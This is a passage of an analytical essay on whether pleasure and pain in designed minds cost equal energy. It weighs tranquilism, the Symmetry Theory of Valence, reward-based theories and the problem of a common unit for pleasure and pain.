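With this weighting, dying from full responsiveness has a total valence of −1 unit instead of being negative without limit, and recovering from the edge of death has a total of almost +1. Balduzzi doesn't propose the weighting, but anyone adding up valence across minds of very different sizes must decide whether to use something like it.

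### Is there anything above undisturbed?

On both theories so far, relief is a real pleasure, even if prior need limits how much of it there can be. On the Epicurean view, nothing is better than the absence of pain, and Schopenhauer held that what we call pleasure is just relief from pain. Knutsson (2022) defends a careful version, on which no experience feels better than one that is completely undisturbed. He lists more than a hundred disturbances, including boredom, longing, effort and the feeling of being unlucky.

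Gloor (2017) makes a related claim about well-being in *Tranquilism*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk. He holds that a moment is as good as it can be for someone if and only if they have no craving to change it, and that a lack of pleasure is a problem only for someone who needs pleasure. Someone could accept this and still think some pleasures feel better than neutral. H would then be positive, but producing pleasure would do no good unless it satisfied a craving.

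If Knutsson's stronger claim is right, H is zero. No amount of energy used to run hedonium could outweigh any dolorium, and no sign-reversing map could exist, because pain would have no positive counterpart. A designer could at best build minds without disturbances, which might take very little energy but would add no more to the total than leaving the hardware switched off.

Knutsson gives several reasons for taking the view seriously. It seems to him that changes in how disturbed we are can explain all the variation in how good we feel. He finds nothing positive in his own pleasures when he examines them, and he thinks the wish to escape boredom, frustration and unpleasant wants can explain why people seek pleasure. Writing for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Magnus Vinding similarly suggests that felt needs could drive animals both to avoid harm and to pursue mates. If so, positive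 valence would have given animals no evolutionary advantage.

Pleasures that satisfy no prior need are the best evidence against this view. Knutsson quotes the philosopher Tim O'Keefe's example of someone who is already full, warm and hydrated but accepts a chocolate and greatly enjoys it. Enjoying a stranger's joke or a tune from an open window is a similar case, since the person wasn't missing either. Knutsson replies that the person in the example probably felt some disturbance to begin with. Whenever he attends to his own experience, he notices something unpleasant, even if it is only the pressure of the floor on his feet. The chocolate may have relieved some boredom or tension that the person had overlooked.

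This reply works less well for large pleasures. Suppose someone who notices nothing wrong is in fact 2 units below undisturbed, the supposed ceiling. A great joy that lifts them by 20 units would then take them 18 units above it. Knutsson answers that the unnoticed disturbances may be substantial, and that we may not be able to compare the sizes of such differences. But for the joy not to pass the ceiling, the person must have started at least 20 units below it while noticing nothing wrong. If introspection can miss that much, Knutsson's own failure to find anything positive in pleasure is also weak evidence.

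Knutsson has some support from Roger Thisdell, a meditation teacher, who says that a drug famous for producing bliss felt no better than the closest he has come to being undisturbed. Another person Knutsson consulted reported sometimes noticing no disturbance at all, for example while meditating. These reports are few and they disagree, so they can't settle the matter.

Keramati and Gutkin face a related problem, and admit that their theory doesn't yet cover rewards such as company and novelty, which have no known set point. To explain why animals overeat rich food, they add a bonus, T, to the reward for eating it, regardless of the animal's need. They show that when drive is the squared distance from the set point, the bonus has the same effect on eating as a higher set point. If a snack adds 2 units of energy and T is 12, an animal with a set point of 50 eats as if its set point were 53.

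The two descriptions predict the same eating but different total gains. If the bonus is real, an animal that eats the snack and then burns it off gains 12 units each time, because the changes in drive cancel and the bonus remains. If the animal merely has a higher set point, it gains nothing. We therefore can't tell from what animals eat whether rich food gives pleasure beyond need or relieves a need that the food itself created. If the bonus is real, prior need doesn't limit pleasure, and a designer can set the bonus to −12 as easily as 12.

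Human introspection is also a poor guide to what designed minds could feel. Knutsson suggests that constant low-level worry or discontent may have helped our ancestors survive, which would explain why people struggle to identify an undisturbed moment. A designer could leave those disturbances out. If a mind without them still preferred tasting chocolate to not tasting it, and the taste had relieved nothing, Knutsson could not explain the preference in his usual way.

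## Valence as the symmetry of an experience

The Symmetry Theory of Valence equates how pleasant an experience is with how symmetrical it is, whatever caused it and whatever it makes the person do. The theory starts from cases like the enjoyment of a tune, which is hard to explain if pleasure is tied to set points, because a tune meets no obvious need. On this view, food and good news feel good only because they make the experience more symmetrical. Changing the sign of a reward therefore needn't change the sign of the valence, and how hard it is to produce pleasure depends on how hard it is to create this kind of order in a mind.

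### From music to a mathematical object

In *Principia Qualia* (2017), an extract from a short book he wrote in 2016, the philosopher Michael Johnson assumes that every experience corresponds to a mathematical object that matches it in all its features. He also assumes that this object has a rich structure, probably including a geometry, and that valence is a real property of experiences, which someone could in principle measure. He argues that valence is probably a simple property of the whole experience, and proposes that it is the symmetry of the corresponding object.

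A symmetry is a change that leaves an object as it was. A rectangle looks the same after a half turn, a square after a quarter turn and a circle after any turn. Ideally, one would count all of an object's symmetries, but *PrincipiaQualia*, from the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), quotes QRI co-founder Johnson as saying that this may be impossible for large objects in the foreseeable future. QRI's *Symmetry Theory of Valence* presents the link between valence and symmetry as a law of nature that holds for every conscious system, so it would apply to hedonium as well as to brains.

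Much of the evidence comes from music, which people enjoy more than its usefulness seems to explain. Johnson cites research suggesting that infants of two and four months already prefer consonant sounds, and notes that two favourite songs played at once sound much worse than either alone. *The Symmetry Theory of Valence 2020 Overview* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2020) connects this to the physics of sound. Two piano notes a semitone apart, at 440 and 466 vibrations per second, together swell and fade 26 times a second, which most people find rough. Notes an octave apart, at 440 and 880, fit together exactly because one vibrates twice as fast as the other. Adding an echo to a recording of a crying baby evens out the roughness and makes the sound less irritating. Gómez-Emilsson gives little weight to the appeal of symmetrical faces as evidence, because evolution already explains it.

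A commenter on Johnson's extract suggested that symmetry merely triggers pleasure. The musical examples fit that view equally well. The theory also allows many exceptions because it concerns the symmetry of the experience, not of the thing experienced. Rich food isn't symmetrical, but according to the theory it makes the eater's experience symmetrical. Someone who stares at a cathedral soon stops enjoying it, which Gómez-Emilsson explains by saying that the brain adds dissonance when it has nothing left to learn. That may be true, but a supporter could use it to explain away any symmetrical pattern that people find dull.

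### Measuring harmony in a brain

Testing the theory properly requires a measure of symmetry inside the brain. Gómez-Emilsson's proposal builds on work by the neuroscientist Selen Atasoy, who breaks brain activity down into harmonics, the natural vibrations of the brain's network of connections, and measures the strength of each. This is like working out which piano keys someone pressed, and how hard, from the combined sound. Gómez-Emilsson would then compare every pair of harmonics and add up the consonance, dissonance and noise they produce. Mostly consonant pairs should mean a pleasant experience and mostly dissonant pairs an unpleasant one, while noise should be neutral.

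In 2020, Gómez-Emilsson described this analysis as unfinished. He said a positive result would validate the theory but a negative one wouldn't refute it, since symmetry could show up in the brain in other ways. In 2021, Johnson said the group was working with scans of meditators and of people who had taken MDMA, and hoped to have a paper under review within six months. QRI's page about the theory, which dates from 2024 or later, lists essays and videos but no experimental results. *From Neural Activity to Field Topology*, a QRI essay also from 2024 or later, describes tests of the group's newer ideas as still in development.

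Supporters cite results from other people's experiments. In a 2019 study of meditators in blissful states of concentration, Paul Dennison recorded a brain rhythm of 5.6 cycles per second together with one of 11.23, almost exactly an octave higher. Gómez-Emilsson says this would be surprising under any other theory. He also cites recordings of people on the psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT, in which different parts of the brain fluctuated together across a wide range of frequencies. But he expects very bad experiences to produce a lot of coordinated activity too. If half of the brain keeps one rhythm and the other half a slightly different one, average coordination is high and dissonance may be at its greatest. 5-MeO-DMT can produce the best or the worst experience of a person's life, so we can't tell from coordination alone which one someone is having.

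Johnson proposed three tests of his own but did not report carrying them out. The first was to check whether pleasant brain states are easier to compress, as a computer compresses a file, because symmetrical patterns repeat. The second was to stimulate the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, with magnetic pulses at harmonious frequencies such as 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 cycles per second, and then at 1.01, 2.01, 3.98, 6.02 and 7.99. He predicted that the harmonious set would feel much better. The third was a cheaper version of the second, using an earpiece to stimulate the vagus nerve in time with music.

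The stimulation tests are more useful because their predictions are specific and would surprise most neuroscientists. In an EEG experiment with ordinary sounds, thirty participants rated consonant sounds as pleasant and dissonant ones as unpleasant, but Johnson considers that pattern too obvious to count as a novel prediction. The compression test may not distinguish agony from bliss. According to QRI, the theory implies that extremely bad experiences contain little information, just as extremely good ones do, so both should compress equally well. The way a throbbing toe can crowd out every other thought seems to support this.

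*A review of Principia Qualia* doubts that any of these tests would tell us much without a wider theory of consciousness, since a correlation between symmetrical brain states and good moods wouldn't show that they are the same thing. A clear positive result from the thalamus test would still be hard to dismiss.

### Which object, and which symmetry?

Nobody can yet write down the mathematical object for any experience. This matters because the same information can be symmetrical in one format and not in another. The string 0110 reads the same backwards. If a computer stores every string with the bits in its second half flipped, 0110 becomes 0101, which does not read the same backwards. No information is lost, because the bits can be flipped back, but an experience described by this string would look more pleasant in the first format than in the second.

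QRI accepts that the theory would be ill-defined if the choice of object were arbitrary. It suggests that the right object may be the physical description of whatever produces consciousness, or the object that requires the least translation from physical data. Johnson expects the object to have a well-defined distance between any two points. Closer To Truth's *QRI's State Space, Qualia Formalism, Valence Realism* describes it as an "information geometry of mind". An engineer could not work out what to build from these descriptions.

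It is also unclear which changes should count as symmetries. Reversing the string 0110 leaves it unchanged, but reversing 0011 gives 1100. If any rearrangement of the four positions counts, the two strings are equally symmetrical, because each has four rearrangements that leave it unchanged: do nothing, swap the zeros, swap the ones, or do both swaps. One critic knew of no interesting symmetry of the brain, since reflecting it front to back would swap the frontal lobes with the visual areas.

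Johnson replied that the right measure should be obvious once we have a full theory of consciousness, and would probably come from physics. He conceded that his formal theory depends on something that does not yet exist. Nobody can yet use the hypothesis to calculate the valence of any mind, though it may still be worth pursuing.

Critics have also asked why symmetry should feel good. One compared the theory to a claim that you can tell how well a video-game character is doing by checking whether the 0s and 1s in the console's memory come in long runs or alternate quickly. Even if this worked, it would be a coincidence and not an explanation. Johnson answered that the brain may compute by moving towards harmony, in which case its large-scale patterns would reveal how well it was doing. When a neuroscience researcher asked him about the link between dissonance and suffering, he called it an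 educated guess that he couldn't deduce from his assumptions, and compared it to basic facts of physics such as gravity. Any theory that equates a feeling with something physical may have to assume a link it can't deduce. But physicists accept gravity because they can measure it, and Johnson has no comparable measurements.

Another critic described an artificial agent that seeks rewards, nurses its injuries and takes painkillers. A programmer could make the agent seek symmetrical internal states, avoid them or ignore them, and reversing its rewards wouldn't reliably reverse its symmetry. Johnson agreed that an agent's behaviour could in principle fail to match its valence. But he thought that an agent that sought its own suffering would be orders of magnitude harder to build than a normal one, and that a learning agent on an ordinary computer would probably have only small fragments of experience.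 If he is right about ordinary computers, software alone can't make hedonium, because the symmetry has to be in the physical system. We could then ask how much pleasure a system yields per joule, but not per computation.

### What is the opposite of symmetry?

The resources needed to produce pain depend on what makes an experience bad, which supporters of the hypothesis have described in different ways. Johnson states the hypothesis only in terms of symmetry, which suggests that painful experiences have less of it. In that case, almost any random arrangement would be painful, and pleasant ones would be rare.

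This reading needs a neutral point, which a count of symmetries doesn't provide. The count is never less than 1, because doing nothing leaves any object unchanged. Suppose an experience has 20 parts, and its valence depends on how many rearrangements of them leave it the same. That number ranges from 1, if every part is different, to about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, if all the parts are interchangeable. Counted in doublings, the range is 0 to about 61. If neutral is at 0, there is no pain. If it is at 10, pleasure can reach 51 but pain only −10, so pain is common but fairly mild. If it is at 51, pain can be much more intense than pleasure.

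Gómez-Emilsson expects pure noise to feel like almost nothing, so he rejects the idea that pain is mere disorder. His overview places the worst experiences close to the best ones, describing the worst as highly regular patterns with a few faults that disrupt the whole. *On Rhythms of the Brain* (2022) suggests that the parts of the brain that cause bad feelings work as a "frustration generator", sending waves of internal conflict to the rest of the brain. On this reading, which we can call structured dissonance, pain requires nearly as much organisation as pleasure.

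Structured dissonance should also use about as much energy as harmony. Each frequency in Johnson's dissonant set is within 1 per cent of its harmonious counterpart, so a device would use practically the same power to produce either set. Harmony needs more precise tuning, since there are many ways to be slightly out of tune, but linked oscillators can tune themselves. Buzsáki, in *Oscillatory Synchrony is Energetically Cheap*, writes that no other known mechanism produces synchrony with so little investment, and gives the example of couples who fall into step when they hold hands.

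In the simplest model of two linked oscillators, the gap between them, φ, changes at the rate

Δ − K × sin φ,

where Δ is the difference between their natural speeds and K is the strength of the link. If Δ is 0.1 and K is 0.2, the gap settles at 30 degrees and the two run at the same speed from then on. If K is only 0.05, the link can't make up the difference and they keep drifting apart. A designer who wants lasting dissonance therefore has to keep the links weak or the natural speeds far apart. This is a constraint on the design, but it doesn't obviously require more energy.

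A frustration generator could keep dissonance going even with strong links. In a toy model of this reference's own, three units can each be up or down, and every link pushes the two units it joins towards opposite states. At least one link always fails, because if two units are opposite, the third has to match one of them. If each link that succeeds scores 1 and each that fails scores −1, this triangle can score at most 1, while a triangle whose links push towards equal states can score 3. The frustrated triangle scores −3 when all its units are equal, but it won't stay there, because flipping any one unit makes two links succeed. In this model, perfect harmony sustains itself, but the worst dissonance lasts only if an engineer holds it in place. Holding the units fixed might take very little energy, though, so this difference too may be mainly a matter of design.

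QRI also describes the opposite of symmetry as antisymmetry. It pairs good, bad and neutral experiences with symmetry, antisymmetry and asymmetry, and gives a major chord, nails on a chalkboard and white noise as examples. In mathematics, a pattern is antisymmetric if reflection turns every value into its opposite. If pain were antisymmetric in this strict sense, pleasure and pain would be equally orderly, and an engineer could turn one into the other by reversing the sign of half the pattern. But a pure tone is symmetric when reflected around a peak of its wave and antisymmetric when reflected around a point where the wave crosses zero, so on this strict reading the same tone would have to be both pleasurable and painful.

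### Rarity, energy and description length

Strings of 20 bits show how much these differences matter. Each of the 1,048,576 possible strings has ten mirrored pairs (the first and last bits, the second and second to last, and so on). If all ten pairs match, the string is a palindrome, which here stands for pleasure. The other rows of the table show which strings could stand for pain if pain were structured dissonance, antisymmetry or merely a lack of symmetry.

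| What the string stands for | Pairs that differ | Number of strings | Entropy removed | Minimum energy at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | None | 1,024 | 10 bits | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ J |
| Pain as structured dissonance | Exactly one | 10,240 | 6.7 bits | 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰ J |
| Pain as antisymmetry | All ten | 1,024 | 10 bits | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ J |
| Pain as lack of symmetry | At least one | 1,047,552 | 0.0014 bits | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ J |

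Entropy here measures how many possibilities remain open. A random string has 20 bits of entropy and a random palindrome has 10, because the first half determines the second. A machine can turn any random string into a palindrome by copying the first half backwards over the second, which erases ten bits. Erasing a bit gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. This result from the physics of computing is called Landauer's limit. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so making the palindrome this way gives off at least about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules.

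The machine uses this energy only once, unless noise disturbs the string. If noise scrambled the second half once per second, restoring the palindrome would take another 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules each time. Restoring an antisymmetric string would take the same amount. If pain were just a lack of symmetry, the string would almost never need restoring, because noise nearly always turns one asymmetrical string into another.

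Pain is the common state only if it is a mere lack of symmetry. In that case it covers 99.9 per cent of the strings, and anyone who put minds together at random would almost always cause suffering. In larger systems, this imbalance grows much faster than the energy needed to produce symmetry. Only about one in 10³⁰ strings of 200 bits is a palindrome, so nobody would find one by trial and error. But a machine that mirrors one half onto the other needs to erase only 100 bits, ten times as many as before, so the rarity of palindromes matters very little to someone who knows how to build them.

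If symmetry makes an experience pleasant, pleasant states take fewer bits to specify than unpleasant ones. To specify a particular 20-bit palindrome, a designer needs ten bits and an instruction to mirror them. If one pair differs, the designer needs about 3.3 more bits to say which. A typical random string takes all 20. However, this saving applies only to the blueprint. The ten bits that specify a palindrome usually aren't a palindrome themselves, so if symmetry has to be physically present to feel good, the designer still needs all 20 bits of hardware. And a designer who would accept any asymmetrical string can generate one at random instead of specifying it.

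### Gwern's entropy argument

The writer Gwern raised entropy in the comments on *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, where Shulman had proposed that H equals D by default. Gwern noted that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and asked why we should expect as many pleasant mental states as painful ones. Gwern added that pleasure seems hard to induce, whereas stimulating a peripheral nerve easily causes horrific pain. Shulman replied that these were the kind of evolutionary arguments he had already set aside. Gwern answered that the point was about thermodynamics. If painful states have high entropy and pleasant ones have low entropy, pleasure is intrinsically harder to create and maintain.

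Shulman agreed that a working body has lower entropy than a failing one. Evolution attaches pain to failure, so in animals pain goes with disorder. (He wrote "lower-entropy states", but his argument implies higher-entropy ones.) Evolution can also wire pain quite directly to certain nerves, because pressure or heat on one spot is a useful sign of damage, while good things are harder to detect. Shulman saw no need for artificial minds to copy either arrangement.

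This is a good answer if valence is a signal with a certain function. In a reward-learning agent, valence comes from the number the agent receives rather than from the disorder in its damaged body, so a programmer can assign a reward of 8 to a broken leg. A designer can likewise put set points anywhere. Shulman's point also explains why pain is easier to cause than pleasure in humans. QRI treats that difference as evidence for the symmetry theory, arguing that pleasant states need more coordination, but differences in wiring would explain it equally well.

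If valence is the structure of the experience itself, Shulman's reply fails, because evolution never assigned pleasure to order and there is no assignment for a designer to leave out. Making a disordered experience pleasant would be logically impossible. Gwern's conclusion still doesn't follow automatically, because it also requires pain to be disordered. If pain is structured dissonance or antisymmetry, it has low entropy too, and the table shows little or no difference in energy. The number of ways to die is also weak evidence, because the theory concerns order in the experience, and a failing body can have an orderly experience.

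Even if pain is only a lack of symmetry, pleasure may take only slightly more energy to produce. Suppose that running a 20-bit string takes 10⁻¹⁸ joules per second whatever its pattern, and that a palindrome and an asymmetrical string yield equal amounts of pleasure and pain. Creating the palindrome adds about 3 per cent to the energy used in the first second. If nothing disturbs the string for 1,000 seconds, the addition falls to 0.003 per cent of the total, and D is barely greater than H. If the palindrome has to be rebuilt every second, the difference stays at 3 per cent, and it would be larger on hardware that ran closer to Landauer's limit. Pain would keep this advantage only on hardware that let its bits drift, because a machine that corrects its errors has to restore every disturbed bit, whether or not the pattern is symmetrical.

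## Whether pleasure and pain share a unit

The comparison between palindromes and asymmetrical strings assumed that one yields as much pleasure as the other yields pain. Every claim that H equals D needs a similar assumption, and Knutsson (2017) doubts that anyone has given it a clear meaning. He asks whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. We could call a unit of fear a "fearon" and a unit of pride a "pridon", but we couldn't say which a joule produces more of, because nobody has defined how much fear or pride each unit contains. He doesn't claim that pleasure and pain are exactly like this, but Shulman compared their units without defining either.

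Beyond the difficulty of measuring pleasure and pain, Knutsson's essay on measuring happiness and suffering asks whether they come in amounts that anyone could add and subtract at all. A net total requires one ratio scale for everybody, like metres for length. It has to make sense to say that Ann's suffering is twice as large as the happiness of each of Ben, Chloe and Diana, so that their total is −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1. He reports that most economists reject such a scale. Good and bad things can come in degrees without sharing a scale. A person can have closer friendships than before and be more deceived than before, but it hardly makes sense to call the friendship five times as large as the deception.

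### Changing one unit and not the other

Suppose hedonium yields 6 units of pleasure per joule and dolorium yields 6 units of pain per joule. A critic might accept every comparison between two pleasures or between two pains, but think that all the pains should have larger or smaller numbers relative to the pleasures.

| Pain numbers multiplied by | H | D | D/H | Share of energy hedonium needs to break even |
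|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 10 | 91% |

If a toothache is twice as bad as a headache in one row, it is twice as bad in all of them, so we can't determine which row is right from evidence about pains alone or pleasures alone. We need a rate for converting between pleasure and pain. The arbitrary size of a unit doesn't matter, because multiplying both poles by 10 would leave D/H at 1.

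We can combine different people's pleasures without an exchange rate between the people by multiplying them. If Ann's pleasure is 2 and Ben's is 3, the product is 6. Measuring Ann's pleasure in units half the size doubles the product for every outcome, so the ranking of outcomes stays the same. But pains of −2 and −3 also multiply to 6, so they get the same score as the pleasures. Skyrms and Narens warn that aggregation becomes problematic once pain is included.

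We could also try to do without units of feeling. *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* distinguishes traditional from negative-leaning utilitarians by the trade-offs they would make between producing hedonium and dolorium. Suppose someone would accept a joule spent on dolorium only in return for ten joules spent on hedonium. They might think that a joule can produce ten times as much pain as pleasure and give the two equal moral weight, or think that it can produce equal amounts of each and give pain ten times the weight. As Knutsson points out, when two utilitarians accept different trade-offs, we can't tell from this alone whether they disagree about morality or about engineering.

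### Candidate units

The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using the smallest noticeable difference in pleasure or pain as the unit. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö also counts differences that people notice only indirectly. Someone may notice no difference between states A and B, or between B and C, but find C worse than A, in which case B must lie between them. Knutsson objects that if Adam can distinguish twice as many levels of displeasure as Bob, Adam may simply be more discriminating. Tännsjö accepts that people with finer sensibility count for more.

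This proposal is much harder to accept for designed minds. A mind that stores its level of pleasure in 10 bits can distinguish 1,024 levels, and one that uses 20 bits can distinguish 1,048,576. On this proposal, ten extra bits of memory could make the greatest pleasure about a thousand times greater. A designer could add the same ten bits for pain. The greatest pleasure and the greatest pain would then need the same amount of memory, but only because storing a given number of levels takes the same memory for either. Knutsson suggests that we might see such a design as cheating.

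Asking people for ratings doesn't provide a unit either. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* proposes that human pleasures and pains span at least two orders of magnitude, so the step from 9 to 10 on a questionnaire could be far larger than the step from 1 to 2. *The Measurement of Pleasure and Pain* reports that older methods don't give valid comparisons even between people.

Shulman also appealed to agents' judgments and choices, which work fairly well for comparing pleasure and pain within one mind. Suppose a mind is indifferent between feeling nothing and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of a particular pleasure and a 20 per cent chance of a particular pain. If it chooses by expected value, then 0.8 × pleasure = 0.2 × pain, so the pain is four times as large as the pleasure.

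Hedonium and dolorium may be separate minds that never choose anything. An engineer could build a judge that experiences a second of each and then decides how much of one would make up for the other. Shulman suggested something similar about people in a comment on his post, where he wrote that someone who had experienced both extreme pains and extreme pleasures would lean less towards avoiding pain. But the engineer also determines how the judge chooses. One judge might want one second of hedonium for each second of dolorium, while another might want a thousand after the same experiences. We would already need to know how the pleasure and the pain compared to know which judge was right.

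Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?* describes a game in which nine language models chose between options worth different numbers of points, based on experiments in which animals choose between getting food and avoiding pain. Even if the models felt something, their choices would give an exchange rate only within each model. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* reports that several independent measures of "functional wellbeing" agree more closely in larger models. It also reports a zero point between good and bad experiences, but says that current systems are not necessarily conscious. The agreement suggests that each large model has a fairly consistent scale, but it can't show that a score of 5 means the same thing in two models.

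Shulman also suggested counting neuron-equivalents. If a unit of either pleasure or pain is a billion operations in whatever produces the feeling, a joule on a given chip can produce as much of one as of the other, and H equals D by definition. Inefficient code would then produce more feeling because it needs more operations to reach the same state. If a unit is something else, we have to know what it is before we can count the neurons that produce it. Knutsson makes the same point about an imagined "hedonometer" that reads feelings from the brain. Someone would first have to calibrate it by deciding which brain process involves twice as much suffering as another involves happiness.

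### Units from the theories themselves

If valence is reward or reward prediction error, the programmer chooses the size of the unit. Daswani and Leike therefore compare only the signs of two agents' happiness, though they had wanted to subtract one agent's happiness from the other's. They add that utility theory usually can't compare different agents either.

The ratio of D to H stays the same only if the programmer rescales both machines' rewards by the same factor. If H and D start out equal, multiplying only hedonium's rewards by 1,000 eventually makes H 1,000 times D, without using more energy.

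As a partial substitute, Daswani and Leike suggest that agent A can calculate B's happiness from B's history and A's own value estimates. Suppose A and B start in the same hall, which both value at 3, and walk into different rooms without getting a reward. Each values its own room at 4 and the other's at 10. With a discount factor of ½, A calculates its own happiness as ½ × 4 − 3 = −1 and B's as ½ × 10 − 3 = 2. B likewise calculates −1 for itself and 2 for A, so each rates the other as happier.

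This method also can't distinguish between the machines with value estimates frozen at −20 and 20. If they receive the same rewards, an observer who applies its own estimates to both will judge them equally happy, although under the error theory one is in permanent bliss and the other in permanent pain.

Free energy has a better unit, the nat, which is the same size in every mind. But the number of nats depends on how a mind models its inputs. If a mind hears a hum through ten microphones and wrongly treats the signals as independent, it multiplies their probabilities and counts the same surprise ten times.

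Balduzzi likewise describes his logarithm as unit-free. Measuring responsiveness in other units multiplies its value by a constant, which doesn't affect the rate at which the logarithm changes. To conclude that a doubling and a halving feel equally strong, we also have to assume that feelings follow relative changes in responsiveness, and that they do so in the same way for increases and decreases. He compares the first assumption to the Weber–Fechner law, a psychological rule that people sense relative rather than absolute changes.

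The symmetry theory doesn't even have an agreed scale. An increase from 1,024 to 2,048 symmetries is one unit if we count doublings, but 1,024 units if we count symmetries.

### One scale or two?

Moen (2012) argues in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* that pleasure and pain lie on a single scale. He responds to the objection that the taste of ice cream, the feeling of being loved and the excitement of a detective story don't seem to have any feeling in common. If they don't, it is hard to see what a scale of pleasure could measure. His view, which he calls dimensionalism, is that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a dimension along which experiences vary, much as sounds vary in loudness. We can compare how loud a symphony, rain and birdsong are, though they sound very different. On this view, we can likewise compare how pleasant experiences are even if they share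 no additional feeling of pleasure.

Moen contrasts dimensionalism with the view, which he attributes to Jeremy Bentham, that every experience comes with a separate feeling of pleasure or pain, like a reading on an inner meter. Someone who eats chocolate while pinching a finger can feel mild pleasure and mild pain at once, which is hard to represent as a single reading. Dimensionalism allows for this because each part of an experience can have its own position on the dimension.

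Moen's examples support an ordering of pleasures and pains better than they support an exchange rate between them. In one example, the first four slices of bread are pleasant to eat, the next two are neutral and any more are painful. This shows that pleasure can pass through neutral into pain, but not how much pain equals a given pleasure. Ecstasy, mild pleasure, neutrality, a mild ache and agony stay in the same order whether we number them 10, 1, 0, −1 and −10 or 10, 1, 0, −10 and −100. A comparison with loudness doesn't help to set the rate, because loudness extends in only one direction from zero. Moen notes that a dimension extending in both directions is unusual, and that it is unclear how an experience at zero differs from one that isn't on the scale at all.

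A theory based on desire comes closer to giving pleasure and pain a common unit. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, argues that a sensation is a pleasure if the person wants to be feeling it for its own sake, and a pain if the person wants not to be feeling it. Wanting and wanting not are the same kind of attitude, so he thinks we can compare their strength. His theory also explains why pleasure and pain are opposites, whereas two different felt qualities, such as middle C on a piano and F sharp on a banjo, needn't be. Moen objects that such theories reverse the order of explanation, since people want pancakes because they taste pleasant. Even if Heathwood is right, we would still need a way to compare the strength of desires in two separately designed minds.

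Many cognitive scientists think that valence serves as a common currency for choice. For example, an animal that has to cross thorns to reach water must weigh the pain against the drink. Barlassina's *Valence* lists further evidence from the philosopher Peter Carruthers for treating valence as one natural kind, such as the finding that paracetamol affects both physical and social pain. But in *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) prefers to speak of a common scale. He argues that positive and negative valence are directly comparable but don't lie on one dimension around a midpoint, since largely separate brain networks process them.

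If Carruthers is right, the brain must have some way of converting between pleasure and pain. This supports a conversion rate within a mind, but a designer could build another mind with a different rate. Carruthers also thinks that valence represents adaptive value, roughly how much something helps or harms an organism's chances of surviving and reproducing. Adaptive value might provide a unit for comparing different animals, but hedonium does not reproduce, so a designer would have to find a substitute.

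A more radical objection is that there is no exchange rate to discover. Knutsson quotes Derek Parfit, who held that a pleasure is greater than a pain if we have reason to choose both over neither, as when someone endures intense cold on a mountain for the view. Knutsson also sympathises with a critic Thomas Hurka imagines, for whom calling a pain more intense than a pleasure just means the pain is more evil than the pleasure is good. On this view, H = D is partly a value judgement, so engineering alone can't settle it, and we can't separate measurement from moral weighting as Shulman wanted to.

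### Efficiency and intensity

Knutsson points out that the most efficient hardware need not produce the most intense experiences, so even if pleasure and pain shared a unit, we could learn little about those experiences from H and D.

Suppose that producing x units of either pleasure or pain per second takes 1 + x² joules per second, where the 1 is the baseline energy needed to run a mind. An intensity of 1 yields half a unit per joule, while an intensity of 100 yields only about 0.01. If pleasure can't go above 1 but pain can reach 100, both still have the same maximum efficiency of half a unit per joule. Dolorium would then consist of mild pains, since they yield the most pain per joule. Someone who wanted to cause the worst possible pain could still do so using 10,001 joules per second, and no pleasure could be as intense.

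### How much a sign-reversing map can settle

If a theory permits a sign-reversing map, we can define a pleasure and a pain as equal when the map turns one into the other. Nobody has a comparable way to equate fear and pride. This definition also solves the problem of machines with different reward scales, because the reversed machine keeps the scale of the original. Barlassina's theory suggests another such map. He holds that a pleasant experience carries the command "More of me!" and an unpleasant one "Less of me!", so a designer could try swapping the commands without changing their strength.

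To say which pain equals a given pleasure, we need a reason to choose one map between them over another. If valence is reward, one map flips the sign of every reward, so it turns 3 into −3. Another multiplies positive rewards by −10 and divides negative ones by −10, so it turns 3 into −30 and −30 back into 3. Neither needs much computation, and applying either one twice restores the original rewards, but they match a pleasure of 3 with different pains.

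The second map changes how rewards add up. Rewards of 3 and −3 total zero, but the map turns them into −30 and 0.3, which total −29.7. A map that preserves the relation between rewards and their sums must multiply every reward by the same negative number, −c. Applying the map twice multiplies each reward by c², which restores the original only if c is 1. The structure of the theory therefore favours the map that only changes the sign.

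A critic could still say that a reward of −3 feels ten times as strong as a reward of 3. If valence is the reward number itself, this claim makes no sense, though the critic may take that as a reason to reject the theory. If feelings merely depend on the number, the critic needs a rule that gives negative numbers more weight, and the computation doesn't provide one. But Knutsson could reply that it doesn't provide a rule for equal weight either. The map makes it simplest to assume that mirrored states have equal magnitude, but we still have to assume it.

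The map also can't give H and D definite values. They are the highest rates that any design can achieve, and if a programmer can multiply rewards by ten without using more energy, the rates have no maximum until the machine runs out of room for larger numbers. In that case, we can say only that for any hedonium someone builds, someone else could run its mirror image on the same energy. Under some theories, we can't say even this. If positive and negative valence depend on different mechanisms, as Carruthers thinks they do in the brain, changing a sign may not turn one into the other. And if nothing feels better than being undisturbed, as Knutsson suggests, most pains have no positive counterpart.

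## Whether the costs stay equal in a mind that must act and learn

Hedonium and dolorium only have to feel, so a designer can leave their valence "set to maximum", as Shulman put it. A working mind also has to do tasks such as delivering parcels or proving theorems, and on most theories its valence helps it do them. Changing its valence may therefore change how it performs. Pleasure and pain take the same resources in such a mind only if a designer can swap one for the other without reducing output or adding computation.

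The sign-reversing map fails for a mind that must act, because it changes what the mind does. If a delivery robot gets a reward of 5 for each parcel, reversing the sign makes it avoid deliveries. If a constant is added to every reward instead, the robot still delivers parcels, at least if it can't end its task early. On the literal reward theory, adding the constant is enough to make a working robot blissful or miserable. If valence is reward prediction error, the constant stops affecting valence once the robot has learned to predict it, and a robot that knows its job has an average valence of zero. A difference between pleasure and pain is more likely to appear while the robot is still learning, because its predictions are still wrong and it matters whether they are too high or too low.

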